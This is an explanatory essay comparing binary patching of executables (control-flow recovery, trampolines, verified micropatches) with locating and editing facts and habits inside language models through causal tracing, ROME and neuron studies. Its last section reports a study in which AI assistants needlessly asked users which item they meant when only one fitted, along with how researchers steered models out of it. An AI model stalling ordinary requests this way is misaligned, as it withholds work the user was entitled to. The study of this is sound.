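Control-flow recovery produces a control-flow graph, whose nodes are basic blocks (stretches of code that run from start to end without branching) and whose edges are the possible moves between them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *No Bit Left Behind* that recovering the complete graph is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can do it correctly for every program. The difficulty comes from computed jumps, whose targets are calculated only at run time. If a tool misses an edge, the rewritten program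 works until execution takes that path, and then fails.

Most tools rely on heuristics, such as recognising the patterns that a particular compiler uses for computed jumps. Huang and colleagues tried to avoid heuristics entirely. Their tool treats every byte as the possible start of an instruction, translates all the resulting code, and turns each computed jump into a lookup in a table of every possible target. The rewritten programs are much larger and run several times slower. Huang and colleagues describe the work as a deliberate negative result and think the method is unlikely to be practical in its present form.

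Compilers can reduce the guesswork by leaving more information in the file. *Exploiting Control-flow Enforcement Technology for Sound and Precise Static Binary Disassembly* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a marker instruction that a security feature of Intel processors requires at every valid target of a computed jump. Ignoring unmarked targets made their rewriting up to 1.3 times as fast. *Adding Compilation Metadata To Binaries To Make Disassembly Decidable* (2026) proposes adding a little information from the build process to stripped executables. Neither method helps with an old program like Equation Editor, whose compiler left no such information.

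### Does accuracy collapse in large programs?

Duck and colleagues argue that heuristics scale badly. An analysis with 99% accuracy, they write, has an effective accuracy of about 37% on a program 100 times larger, and almost none on one 1,000 times larger. The calculation treats the larger program as 100 units of the original size. A single missed jump can break the program, so the analysis must be right about every unit. If it has a 99% chance with each, its chance with all of them is

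$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

For 1,000 units the chance is about 40 in a million. Chrome is about 1,200 times the size of ls, the small Linux program that lists files, which would lower the chance to roughly six in a million.

Multiplying the chances assumes that success with one unit is independent of success with the others, and that every unit has the same 99% chance. Real programs probably break both assumptions. One compiler usually produces most of a program and uses the same few patterns throughout, so a heuristic that handles the first unit will tend to handle the others. In the extreme case, an analysis gets 99 programs in 100 completely right and always fails on the other one, so its success rate stays at 99% however large the programs are. But a large program is more likely to contain something unusual. Chrome's code section, for example, includes data that confused the simple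 disassembler Duck and colleagues used. The risk does grow with size, but the 37% figure is only an illustration of this, not an estimate.

There is some indirect evidence that failures cluster. Schulte, Brown and Folts (2022), in *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of x86-64 Binary Rewriters*, tested ten tools on 3,344 executables, which they had built from 34 programs with different compilers and settings. They then trained a simple model to predict each tool's success from features of the file, such as whether the developer had stripped it. For the rewriter Zipr the predictions were right 80% of the time, although always guessing failure would have been right only about 52% of the time. Zipr's failures therefore depend partly on properties that a whole file shares. (The test compares files with each other, so it doesn't measure how failures cluster inside one program.)

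E9Patch does worse in the same study than in its developers' own figures, which mainly count the jumps that the tool wrote successfully. Schulte and colleagues checked whether the programs still worked. In the easier task, each tool had to rewrite a program without changing its behaviour, and the program then had to pass a very simple test, such as printing its help text. In the harder task, the tool added code throughout the program to report which parts were running, and the program had to work with a testing system that reads those reports.

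| Tool | Wrote a file in the easier task | Passed the simple run | Passed the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| E9Patch | 100% | 78.34% | 36.24% |
| Zipr | 100% | 100% | 48.11% |
| ddisasm | 88.87% | 85.91% | 70.15% |

The most successful tool in the harder test, ddisasm, turns the executable back into assembly code and so depends on the kind of analysis that E9Patch avoids. The comparison somewhat favours ddisasm and Zipr, because their developers fixed faults found during the study. Still, leaving the code in place evidently doesn't guarantee a working program. E9Patch also needs a separate disassembler to supply the position and length of the instructions, and relies on that information being correct.

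### A middle course

A tool can also move the code and keep trampolines for the jumps it cannot analyse. *Zipr* (2023) places a trampoline at each target of a computed jump and arranges the remaining code around these trampolines. *Incremental CFG Patching for Binary Rewriting* (Meng and Liu, 2021) describes a more flexible version. The tool copies functions to a new part of the file, inserts the added code in line, and corrects every jump it can analyse. It leaves a trampoline to the new copy wherever an uncorrected jump might still land in the old code.

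Meng and Liu distinguish three ways the analysis can fail. If it reports a failure on a function, the tool leaves that function unpatched and patches the others. If it finds a jump target that doesn't exist, the tool adds an unnecessary trampoline, which may slow the program a little. If it misses a real target, the tool omits a necessary trampoline, and the program may run incorrectly. Meng and Liu therefore prefer an analysis that finds too many targets to one that finds too few. For example, when they are unsure how long a table of jump addresses is, they copy too many entries to a new location and leave the original table unchanged. The program never uses the extra entries.

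The user chooses how much to correct. Meng and Liu tested three settings on 19 benchmark programs, with an empty addition in every basic block. They also filled the old code with invalid instructions before placing the trampolines, so that execution arriving at an unexpected point would fail at once. All 19 programs ran correctly in every setting. On Intel-type processors the extra running time was:

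| What the tool corrects | Average | Worst program |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps and calls with fixed targets | 2.95% | 16.77% |
| Also tables of jump addresses | 1.35% | 3.31% |
| Also function pointers | 0.18% | 1.20% |

The gap between these figures and 110.81% exists mainly because execution rarely leaves the new copy, whereas E9Patch jumps to added code and back for every patched instruction. However, the new copy makes the file 64% larger on average. Meng and Liu also used a newer set of benchmarks than Duck and colleagues, but that can hardly explain the gap.

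The tool can also patch only part of a program. One diagnostic program had to monitor 700 of the 12,644 functions in a graphics driver. The job took 30 minutes with an older version of the rewriting software, which relied heavily on breakpoints in this driver. Meng and Liu's changes reduced the time to 30 seconds.

The fastest setting is also the least safe, because it requires the tool to identify every function pointer correctly. If the tool mistakes an ordinary number for a pointer and changes it, the program calculates with the wrong number. If it misses a pointer, a comparison between two pointers to the same function may fail. Docker, which is written in Go, loads a pointer to a function and adds one to it to skip a no-operation instruction at the function's start. A tool that redirected the pointer without accounting for the addition would send execution into the middle of the new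 code. Meng and Liu's tool tracks such additions, but the fastest setting still failed on Docker because of the tables in which Go lists its functions. When the tool left function pointers unchanged, Docker passed their tests and ran 6.98% slower on average.

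## What keeps a binary patch local, and how that is checked

Like an edit, a patch is local if behaviour outside its scope stays the same, however many bytes have changed. Five conditions let a patch stay local and let someone confirm that it has:

1. The patcher can name the place exactly.
2. The changed bytes have an effect only when the processor executes them.
3. The patcher knows what enters and leaves the place: registers, memory and the return address.
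4. The rest of the program keeps its meaning.
5. The patcher can specify the intended change and check it.

The one-byte patch to the small C program changes the byte at 0x100000ef9, and that address is enough to specify the location. Specifying the location is harder when it is unclear where instructions begin. On 32-bit ARM processors, the same bytes can belong to either of two instruction sets, and a value computed at run time may determine which. A compiler may also have copied a short function into each of its callers, so that a flaw in the function appears at several addresses and patching one leaves the others vulnerable.

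The length checks in Equation Editor take effect only when the program copies a font name, but a change to data can affect any part of the program that reads it. If two functions print the same message, the linker may have stored the text once, so a patcher who rewords it for one function also changes it for the other. Some programs also read their own instructions as data, for example to compute a checksum at startup. Such a program may not run after a change to a function that it never calls.

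In *Discovering and Repairing Flaws in C Binaries Without Requiring Codebase and Instrumentation*, Ferreira and Medeiros use an example function with a 10-byte local buffer on the stack. The next eight bytes hold a saved register value that the calling function needs, and the return address follows. An input of 24 characters fills the buffer, replaces the saved value and overwrites six bytes of the return address. A careless patch that writes to the saved value or the return address does the same damage.

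Finding the program's variables can be harder still. An optimising compiler may keep a variable in a register for part of a function, copy it elsewhere, or recompute it when needed. Zucker, a developer of the patching tool VIBES, therefore doubts that there is a single correspondence between source variables and places in the machine code.

A patch can change the effect of instructions it doesn't modify. If it adds a field to the middle of a record in memory, other functions will still access the later fields at their old positions. Timing can matter too. *Zipr* was designed to avoid frequent trampolines inside time-critical loops, where the extra jumps load the processor's cache and branch predictor. In a program with several threads, one thread can read a shared variable halfway through a change, so even the order of two writes may matter.

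The patch to the C program should change the output only when the user supplies one to five arguments. But a patch can meet its specification and still fail. Microsoft's manual patch to Equation Editor shortened the font name as intended, but the shortened name could still overflow a later buffer.

### Moving a known fix into firmware

*Match & Mend*, whose final version appeared in July 2026, describes a tool that automates much of this in one common situation. A cheap router or camera runs firmware, its built-in software, that includes an old version of an open-source library. The library's developers have fixed a flaw, but the manufacturer has never passed the fix on. Outsiders can't easily replace the whole library, because the manufacturer may have altered the source and they don't know which build options it chose. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, has more than 20 options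 that switch features on or off.

The user gives the tool the old library from the firmware, a fixed version that the user has compiled, and the name of the affected function. The paper lists five challenges. Two are identifying the fix and the flawed code in machine instructions. Two more are connecting the fix to the old library's control flow and data flow, which requires knowing what enters and leaves the flawed code. The fifth is that some instructions change length when they move, which can make the distances between other instructions wrong.

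To find the fix, the tool compares the two versions of the function one basic block at a time. Two blocks match if they contain the same instructions in the same order, with the same operands except for addresses. The patch runs from the first unmatched block to the last, including any matched blocks in between. If no blocks match, the tool moves the whole function.

The paper illustrates the next step, local reassembly, with an invented flaw in the image library libpng. An index has to be greater than zero, but the old code checks only that it isn't zero, so negative values get through. The versions differ in the jump that follows the comparison:

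| Library | Address of the jump | Jumps if the index is | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version in the firmware | 1028 | not zero | 1034 |
| Fixed version, compiled by the user | 4018 | greater than zero | 4026 |
| Firmware version after patching | f018 | greater than zero | 1034 |

The tool writes the fixed blocks into new space starting at f014 and places a branch to them at 1024, where the old blocks began. A jump in the fixed blocks targets 4026, which is the wrong address in the firmware. The block at 4026 perfectly matches the firmware's block at 1034, so the tool sends the jump to 1034. The target is now about 57,000 bytes back instead of 14 bytes ahead, which is too far for the 16-bit form of the jump. The tool uses the 32-bit form, which moves the following instructions two bytes further on, and then corrects the distances this changes.

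References to data take more work. ARM code often finds a piece of text by adding a stored number to the current position in the program, which the processor counts from four bytes after the start of the instruction. In another of the paper's examples, the instruction is at 100c and the stored number is 13f0, so the text is at 100c + 4 + 13f0 = 2400. In the firmware, the instruction moves to 130c and the matching text is at 2500. The tool traces the calculation backwards, writes it as a set of equations and solves for the stored number:

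$$\mathtt{2500} - (\mathtt{130c} + 4) = \mathtt{11f0}$$

(The paper prints 14f0, which would be right only if the instruction had stayed at 100c.) If the firmware doesn't contain the text, the tool copies it into the new space.

### How often the transplant works

The developers first tested the tool on 14 flaws from MAGMA, a benchmark of real flaws in open-source software, choosing only flaws confined to one function. They compiled each vulnerable library at three optimisation levels, which gave 42 builds. A patch succeeded if a known triggering input no longer set off the flaw and the library still passed its test suite, apart from tests that had failed because of the flaw. The tool's patches succeeded in 32 builds, or 76%. It fixed nine flaws at every level, three at some levels and two at none.

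Four of the ten failures came from wrongly matched code. The other six involved two flaws in the image library LibTIFF, where the tool found the right place in the code but failed to track data that reached it through the stack.

The second test used 30 firmware images from commercial devices. The tool patched 126 of 131 vulnerable libraries (96%), counting a library once for each flaw. This rate is higher than in the first test but is weaker evidence, because the developers had no exploits to run against the firmware. Their tests show that the patched libraries still work, not that the flaws are gone. Also, 90 of the 131 cases come from three flaws in zlib, a compression library, and the tool succeeded in all of them. It succeeded in three of seven cases with libpcap, which captures network traffic. All five failures occurred because the underlying analysis software could not build a control-flow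 graph.

The patches are also larger than the word "micropatch" suggests. Fixes of one to 34 lines of source code added an average of 5 to 46 kibibytes to libraries of 65 to 850 kibibytes, partly because the prototype adds space in fixed amounts and partly because it often moves whole functions.

The method requires published source code for a fixed version, and the user must know which function the fix changed. Identifying that function from public vulnerability reports took the developers more time than any other step. For libpcap, the next safe version differed so much from the old one that they had to move the fix into older source code by hand. An outsider could not have repaired Equation Editor this way, because its source was never public.

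### Proving that nothing else changed

Passing a test suite is weak evidence that a patch has left the rest of a system unchanged when that system controls a vehicle or a power grid. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced the Assured Micropatching programme for such systems, which often stay in service for decades. DARPA's *Rapidly Patching Legacy Software Vulnerabilities in Mission-Critical Systems* (2019) describes a micropatch as one that changes the executable as little as possible to achieve its purpose. DARPA also asked for proofs that the fix does not remove or alter the system's original functions. Vanderbilt University's DARPA-funded *Ironpatch* project aimed to prove both that the flaw is gone and that everything else is unchanged.

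The programme aimed to cut the time for testing and deploying a patch from months or years to days. A later summary, DARPA's *Assured MicroPatching (AMP) Program*, says the programme achieved this but doesn't give the number of patches or the time each one took.

The engineering laboratory Draper developed VIBES with Carnegie Mellon University as part of this programme. According to Draper's *How to Deal with Legacy Software Vulnerabilities*, the tool compiles a source-code patch, inserts it into an existing executable and proves that the patch makes only the intended change.

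Zucker shows the file that describes one small patch. The original function returns the number stored at address x. The patch should make it return −1 if x is zero, the usual value of a pointer that points to nothing. The file states where the patch goes (0x10468), how many bytes it replaces (36), which register holds x before and after (R0), and which registers the new code must leave alone. A person or a decompiler (a tool that reconstructs source code from an executable) has to supply these facts to VIBES. Dai and colleagues found errors throughout the output of modern decompilers.

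The file also contains a specification that compares the two versions. If both start with the same memory and the same x, the new version must return −1 when x is zero and the same number as the old version otherwise. Zucker prefers such comparisons because the user only has to specify when the program should behave as before and when it should not, rather than describe everything it does.

Even this short specification leaves out the one case the patch was written for, when x is zero. As printed, it applies only if x is greater than the stack pointer, the register that holds the address of the top of the stack. The comparison is unsigned, so zero can never meet that condition. The unpatched function would therefore satisfy the specification too.

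### What the proof assumes

A companion tool, CBAT, makes the comparison. It joins the two versions of a function into one program, with separate copies of every variable, and works backwards from the required property to a condition on the starting state. A solver then searches for a starting state that breaks the property. Fortuna, Paasch and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *CBAT* on a simplified spacecraft controller. The controller receives numbered commands, including 42 to change course, 59 to write to a log and 64 to deploy a research instrument. The programmer wanted a log entry after every course change, so the code for command 42 continues into the code for 59.

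Suppose someone later removes the logging. The code for 42 now runs into the code for 64, and the spacecraft deploys its instrument whenever it changes course. The deployment code itself has not changed. The user has CBAT check that the new version never calls a function that the old one would not have called on the same input. CBAT reports a violation and gives a starting state that causes it, in which the register for the command holds 42.

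When the solver finds no violation, the result still depends on several assumptions. CBAT examines one function at a time and replaces any other function called from it with a short summary of that function's behaviour, which may be wrong or incomplete. It replaces each loop with a fixed number of repetitions, so it can miss an error that appears only in a later repetition. It also uses a simplified model of the processor. The properties Fortuna and colleagues describe concern registers, memory and calls, so a patch could pass and still make a time-critical loop too slow. Draper itself notes that a change in performance can make it hard to certify a system again.

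Many checks don't finish. Fortuna and colleagues ran CBAT on 2,827 functions that other tools had altered, and it verified 73%. In one of the three collections, about a quarter of the functions exceeded the 1,000-second time limit. CBAT was also checking only that certain registers hold the same values when the function ends.

*VERIBIN* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines a harmless patch more strictly. The patched function may reject more inputs than the original, but it must not accept any that the original rejected. For every input it still accepts, it must write the same values to memory outside its own stack space, return the same result, and call the same functions with the same arguments. In the paper's example, a function stores a number in an array of 1,024 entries and rejects positions that are too high. The patch makes it reject negative positions as well, and nothing changes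 for positions 0 to 1,023.

The tool classified 93% of 86 pairs of executables correctly. Its only mistakes were rejecting patches that were safe by this definition. It does not check whether a patch fixes the flaw, and it relies on rules of thumb to decide which inputs a function rejects. One rule treats a path through the function as error handling if it is less than 0.8 times the average length. When a patch replaces one function call with another that does the same job, the tool has to ask a person whether the change is acceptable, because it cannot determine this from the executable.

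### Testing whole programs

Testing is the usual alternative to proof. Ferreira and Medeiros's tool reruns the inputs that crashed the old program, then tries newly generated ones and repeats ordinary tests. Testing requires no assumptions about loops or called functions, but it covers only the inputs tested.

Schulte and colleagues compared ten rewriting tools on 3,344 executables in 2022, and the results depended heavily on the test. With the weakest tools, fewer than 5% of the executables could be rewritten and still pass a simple run. In a harder test, which added code throughout the program, five of the ten tools never produced a working result.

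A few properties of the file predicted much of the failure in the harder test. Zipr succeeded with 65% of the files that could load at any address and whose names the developer had not stripped, and with 32% of the others. A file that can load at any address contains more information about which numbers are addresses. The compiler also mattered. Zipr succeeded with only 24% of the files from Intel's compiler, which places data among the instructions, against 57% of those from Clang. But ddisasm did slightly better with Intel's files than with Clang's, so a file that is hard for one tool may be easier for another.

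For three server programs, Schulte and colleagues also ran the complete test suites on versions that the tools had rewritten without adding anything:

| Tool | Passed the simple run | Passed the complete test suite |
|---|---|---|
| None (original programs) | 120 | 116 |
| E9Patch | 120 | 116 |
| Zipr | 118 | 108 |
| ddisasm | 120 | 86 |
| Egalito | 46 | 46 |
| Retrowrite | 35 | 16 |
| Reopt | 87 | 8 |

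E9Patch, which leaves the original code in place, did as well as no rewriting. ddisasm broke all 30 versions of the web server lighttpd, although all had passed the simple run. Schulte and colleagues had to switch off one test of the database redis because it checks for a specific name in the program's own record of active function calls. They considered this too internal to count as a change in behaviour, but it is a case of a program inspecting itself.

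These results are four years old and the tools have changed since, but computed jumps are still difficult to handle. *Deterministic Fully-Static Whole-Binary Translation without Heuristics* (2026) reports that recompilers which translate a whole executable without running it still have trouble with fairly simple benchmark programs, because they rely on heuristics to determine where those jumps lead.

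## Finding where to edit in a neural network

Every weight in a published model has an exact address, just as every byte in an executable does. In OLMo-1B, a small open language model, `model.layers.1.mlp.down_proj.weight[1764, 1710]` names a single number in the second layer. It sets how much MLP neuron 1710 adds to dimension 1764 of the residual stream for each unit of activation. A local patch requires an exact address, but it is hard to find which weights produce a given behaviour. Anyone who can read the comparison instruction in the small C program can see that it decides which message the program prints, whereas reading a weight's value doesn't reveal which answers depend on it.

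When a researcher set this weight to zero, OLMo-1B's perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text rose from 17.4 to 2,884.3. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that split its probability evenly among 17 tokens, including the correct one, at every step would score 17. Given "Paris is in France. Tokyo is in", the damaged model repeated "the ocean" over and over.

The researcher then froze all the existing weights and trained one new vector, added to row 1764 of the same matrix, for 400 steps on a laptop. The training target was the undamaged model's predictions. The model's loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, had gone from 2.86 to 7.97. The repair brought it down to 3.23, about 93% of the way back:

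$$\frac{7.97-3.23}{7.97-2.86}\approx 0.93$$

Training spread its changes over tens of entries in row 1764, which has one entry for every neuron in the block, rather than restoring the one missing number. The changes barely resembled the original row, with a cosine similarity of 0.13 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Keeping only the 16 largest changes made the repair much worse. Other neurons apparently now supply most of what neuron 1710 used to supply. So even when one address is demonstrably necessary, a repair can work by changing others.

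### Tracing a fact through the network

Deleting weights one at a time is no way to search a model that has billions of them. The best-known alternative is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed to find where a model recalls a fact. Causal tracing changes activations while the model runs, and the weights stay the same throughout. For the fact that the Space Needle, a tower, is in Seattle, it works like this:

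1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown", save the internal state at every token and layer, and note the probability of "Seattle".
2. Run the same prompt again, but add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens as soon as they leave the embedding. The model now has little information about which building the prompt names, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. Run the noisy prompt once more, but at one token and one layer overwrite the state with the copy from step 1. Let the later layers compute from there, and see how far the probability recovers.

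Repeating step 3 for every token and layer produces a grid of recoveries. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, express each one as a percentage of the probability lost:

$$100\times\frac{P_{\text{restored}}-P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives a Space Needle example in which noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.462, it would recover 0.461 of the 0.922 lost, or 50%.

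Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-weight model. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only what the MLP blocks had added at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. States near the end of the network, at the last token of the prompt, also had a strong effect, as expected, because the model computes its answer from them.

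Meng and colleagues also held the MLP blocks at the subject token in their noisy state while restoring other states. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, which suggests that the recovery depends on the MLP blocks in later layers. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add facts about it to the stream, and that attention later carries those facts to the end of the prompt.

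The method is less precise than the grid makes it look. A single block adds so little that researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers together, often five or ten. A trace therefore points to a stretch of layers, each with millions of weights. The result can also change with the wording of the prompt. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) traced the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL with three prompts and got layers 16, 12 and 20. Two wordings of the Space Needle fact gave layers 18 and 14. These are only a few examples from a software tool demonstration, but they point to a practical problem for single-layer methods, which have to pick one layer for an edit that must work for every wording.

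### Does the trace show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues used their traces to choose a layer for ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method that changes one MLP matrix so that the model states a new fact about a subject. ROME worked well, and many readers took its success as confirmation that the trace had located the fact. Hase and colleagues tested that inference in 2023.

Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, completes correctly. Editors of GPT-J usually changed layers between 4 and 9, but many of the facts traced to layers 1–3 or 16–20. For each fact, Hase and colleagues made the edit at nine layers, one at a time, and compared its success at each layer with the strength of the trace there. They measured success as the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved. For example, an edit that raises the new answer's probability from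 0.10 to 0.91 scores 0.81/0.90, or 90%.

Hase and colleagues found that a stronger trace at a layer, taken as a sign that the model stores the fact there, generally did not predict a more successful edit. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between trace strength and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the trace raised this to 94.8%.

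ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. Scores so close to the maximum leave little variation for a trace to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the last layer's poor results. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets. And because ROME's edits worked at nearly every tested layer, their success at the traced layer is no evidence that the fact was stored there.

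Hase and colleagues tested one variant of the editing task in which the editor works on the noisy prompt and tries to restore the correct answer, as the restoring step in tracing does. Stronger traces went with better edits in this variant, but always choosing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using the trace to choose.

A trace can correctly show where a model recalls a fact and still be a poor guide to where to edit. Tracing identifies states that carry enough information to restore the old answer. An edit only has to put something into the stream that later layers will turn into a new answer, and every block writes to that stream. Programs behave the same way. Suppose one function looks up a price and passes it through five others, the last of which prints it. A debugger can correctly show that the price comes from the first function, but a patcher can still change the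 printed price in any of the others. That patch's success would not be evidence of where the program looks up the price.

An example from Benz and colleagues fits this explanation. Before any edit, they tracked GPT-2 XL's top ten guesses for "Elon Musk was born in" at each layer, and nothing related to South Africa appeared until layer 39. They then used ROME at layer 17 to change the birthplace to Germany, and "Germany" was the top guess by layer 24. If the edit had replaced the old fact where the model normally recalls it, they would have expected "Germany" to appear near layer 39. It appeared 15 layers earlier, so the edit seems to have acted before the normal recall process. Editing at layer 7, which a trace had identified for this fact, gave similar results.

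Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. The results from GPT-J fit that conjecture, but they undermine the use of a trace to choose among layers.

Causal tracing is a better guide to which token to edit than to which layers. Park and Jo studied masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks in any order instead of writing from left to right. Tracing identified the same place as in ordinary language models, the MLP blocks in the early-to-middle layers at the subject's last token. When Park and Jo tried edits at four token positions, success was highest at that token, nearly as high at the subject's first token, and far lower after the subject. The best range of layers for editing overlapped with the traced range but didn't match it, so they chose the layers by testing them.

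Researchers still disagree about which layers are best to edit. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that most facts share the same best layer. If so, an editor would need to search for that layer only once per model. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) cites recent evidence that editing deeper layers can work better than editing the early MLP blocks. *SCAN* (2026) locates facts in components smaller than a layer and beats competing methods on almost every measure after 1,000 successive edits. But the comparison is between complete methods, so it can't show how much the finer localisation contributed.

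*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) isolates the choice of layers more cleanly. The test uses one editor on Gemma 3, a model that handles images as well as text, and varies only the rule for selecting layers:

| Layers edited | Success on the target | Harder generalisation test | Harder locality test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last three | 94.77 | 70.90 | 19.83 |
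| Chosen by causal tracing | 95.22 | 75.01 | 17.43 |
| Chosen separately for each input | 96.00 | 76.25 | 19.66 |

Choosing layers by causal tracing instead of taking the last three improves generalisation by four points but lowers locality by more than two. This helps somewhat, but far less than knowing an instruction's address helps someone patching an executable.

### Are neurons the natural parts?

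A patcher who has found the right function can narrow the search to a basic block and then to one instruction, because those are the units the compiler produced. The units of a network below the level of the layer are much less clear. For years, most interpretability researchers considered neurons, the obvious candidate, hopeless. In a 2023 study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The usual explanation was superposition, in which each neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts.

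In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish that view, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was mostly wrong. Cammarata reports that preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of neuron "poles" (each neuron has two, its positive and its negative activations) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single job.

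A well-known example of superposition came from an image-recognition network in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who found that circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now says that no later neuron reads the supposed combination, so the network was not storing a car feature there. Cammarata's explanation for neurons that detect puzzling mixtures of things is that they grow offshoots during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and ended up also detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think the things it detects are unrelated.

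In November, Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, published a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which, like DeepSeek-V3, sends each token through a few of its many MLP blocks, or "experts". For each token, they kept the 320 most strongly active of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts and set the others to zero. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

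Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. A second model, given only the description, could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions could also be used to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

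Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a partly similar result the same month in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to the stream instead of what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of a Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. Shone and Dunlap also found, though, that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

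A reply to Goodfire appeared on 28 November. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. The test allowed each model the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted how many neurons it had to keep per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs went up about twentyfold. The number rose in all four families of models without experts:

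| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The reply also qualifies Goodfire's figure of 7.8%, which excludes the neurons in the model's shared expert. That expert processes every token, and the experiment left it intact. If its neurons are counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or needs 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. In two other models with experts, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, the component that decides which tokens each expert receives. inneratom-ai has not yet run that check on the model Goodfire used.

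### Readable, sparse, separable

These studies bear on three different properties, and an editor needs the one with the least evidence.

Most of the 2026 evidence supports the claim that neurons are readable, meaning that people can describe what they do and predict when they will be active. The reply doesn't contradict this, because counting neurons doesn't show whether anyone can describe them. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% figure.

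A model is sparse in its neurons if only a few of them matter for a given input or task. Predicting ordinary text takes hundreds of thousands of neurons per token in the largest Gemma 3 model, but a narrow task can take far fewer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They left the most important MLP neurons unchanged and fixed all the others at their average activations. Leaving about 200 neurons unchanged preserved almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb, while fixing only those 200 nearly eliminated it.

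For an edit, the neurons must also be separable, meaning that someone can change them to alter the intended outputs without affecting others. Neither of the other properties guarantees this. The "John" neuron is highly readable and adds a single concept each time, but rewriting its output to correct a fact about the password cracker would also disturb the answer about the Gospel. The 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found are a small set, but they serve a whole class of sentences, so there is no obvious way to edit them to change the verb after only one particular noun.

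Offshoots cause the same trouble on a smaller scale. Cammarata mentions a Titanic neuron that is also weakly active for other voyages and for steam engines. These associations make sense, but an edit to that neuron could also change the neighbouring facts that locality tests check.

Shone and Dunlap come closest to testing separability. They found that the neurons behind a fact mostly represent concepts related to it, so a person can follow how the model arrives at the answer. But the editor has to change many neurons, not just one, and each probably has other uses. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that most of the methods tested for removing knowledge appear only to hide it. ROME gets around the lack of separate parts by identifying a subject from the combined activations of all the neurons in a layer.

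### Training only the located layers

Most of this work concerns facts. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (October 2026), Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe tried to locate and change a habit instead. They gave models acting as assistants a one-line request, such as to send the draft addressed to Sam, and a list of three items. The models often asked which item the user meant when only one fitted. The researchers screened 13 model families and kept the five that sometimes made this mistake and sometimes acted correctly.

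To locate the decision, they trained a simple classifier at each layer to predict from the residual stream whether the model was about to ask a question. The classifier gave them a direction that separates asking from acting. They then moved the stream along that direction at one layer, at the last token of the prompt, and checked whether the model acted. In every model family, they found a layer where this made the model act instead of asking in 72–100% of the cases where its question was unnecessary. The best layer ranged from 55% to 81% of the way through the network, so they could not have located it in one model from its position in another.

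Random directions reversed almost none of the questions, but they were tested with a milder push, which makes the gap look larger than it is. With that same push, the learned direction still reversed 12–20% of the questions in four families and 75% in the fifth.

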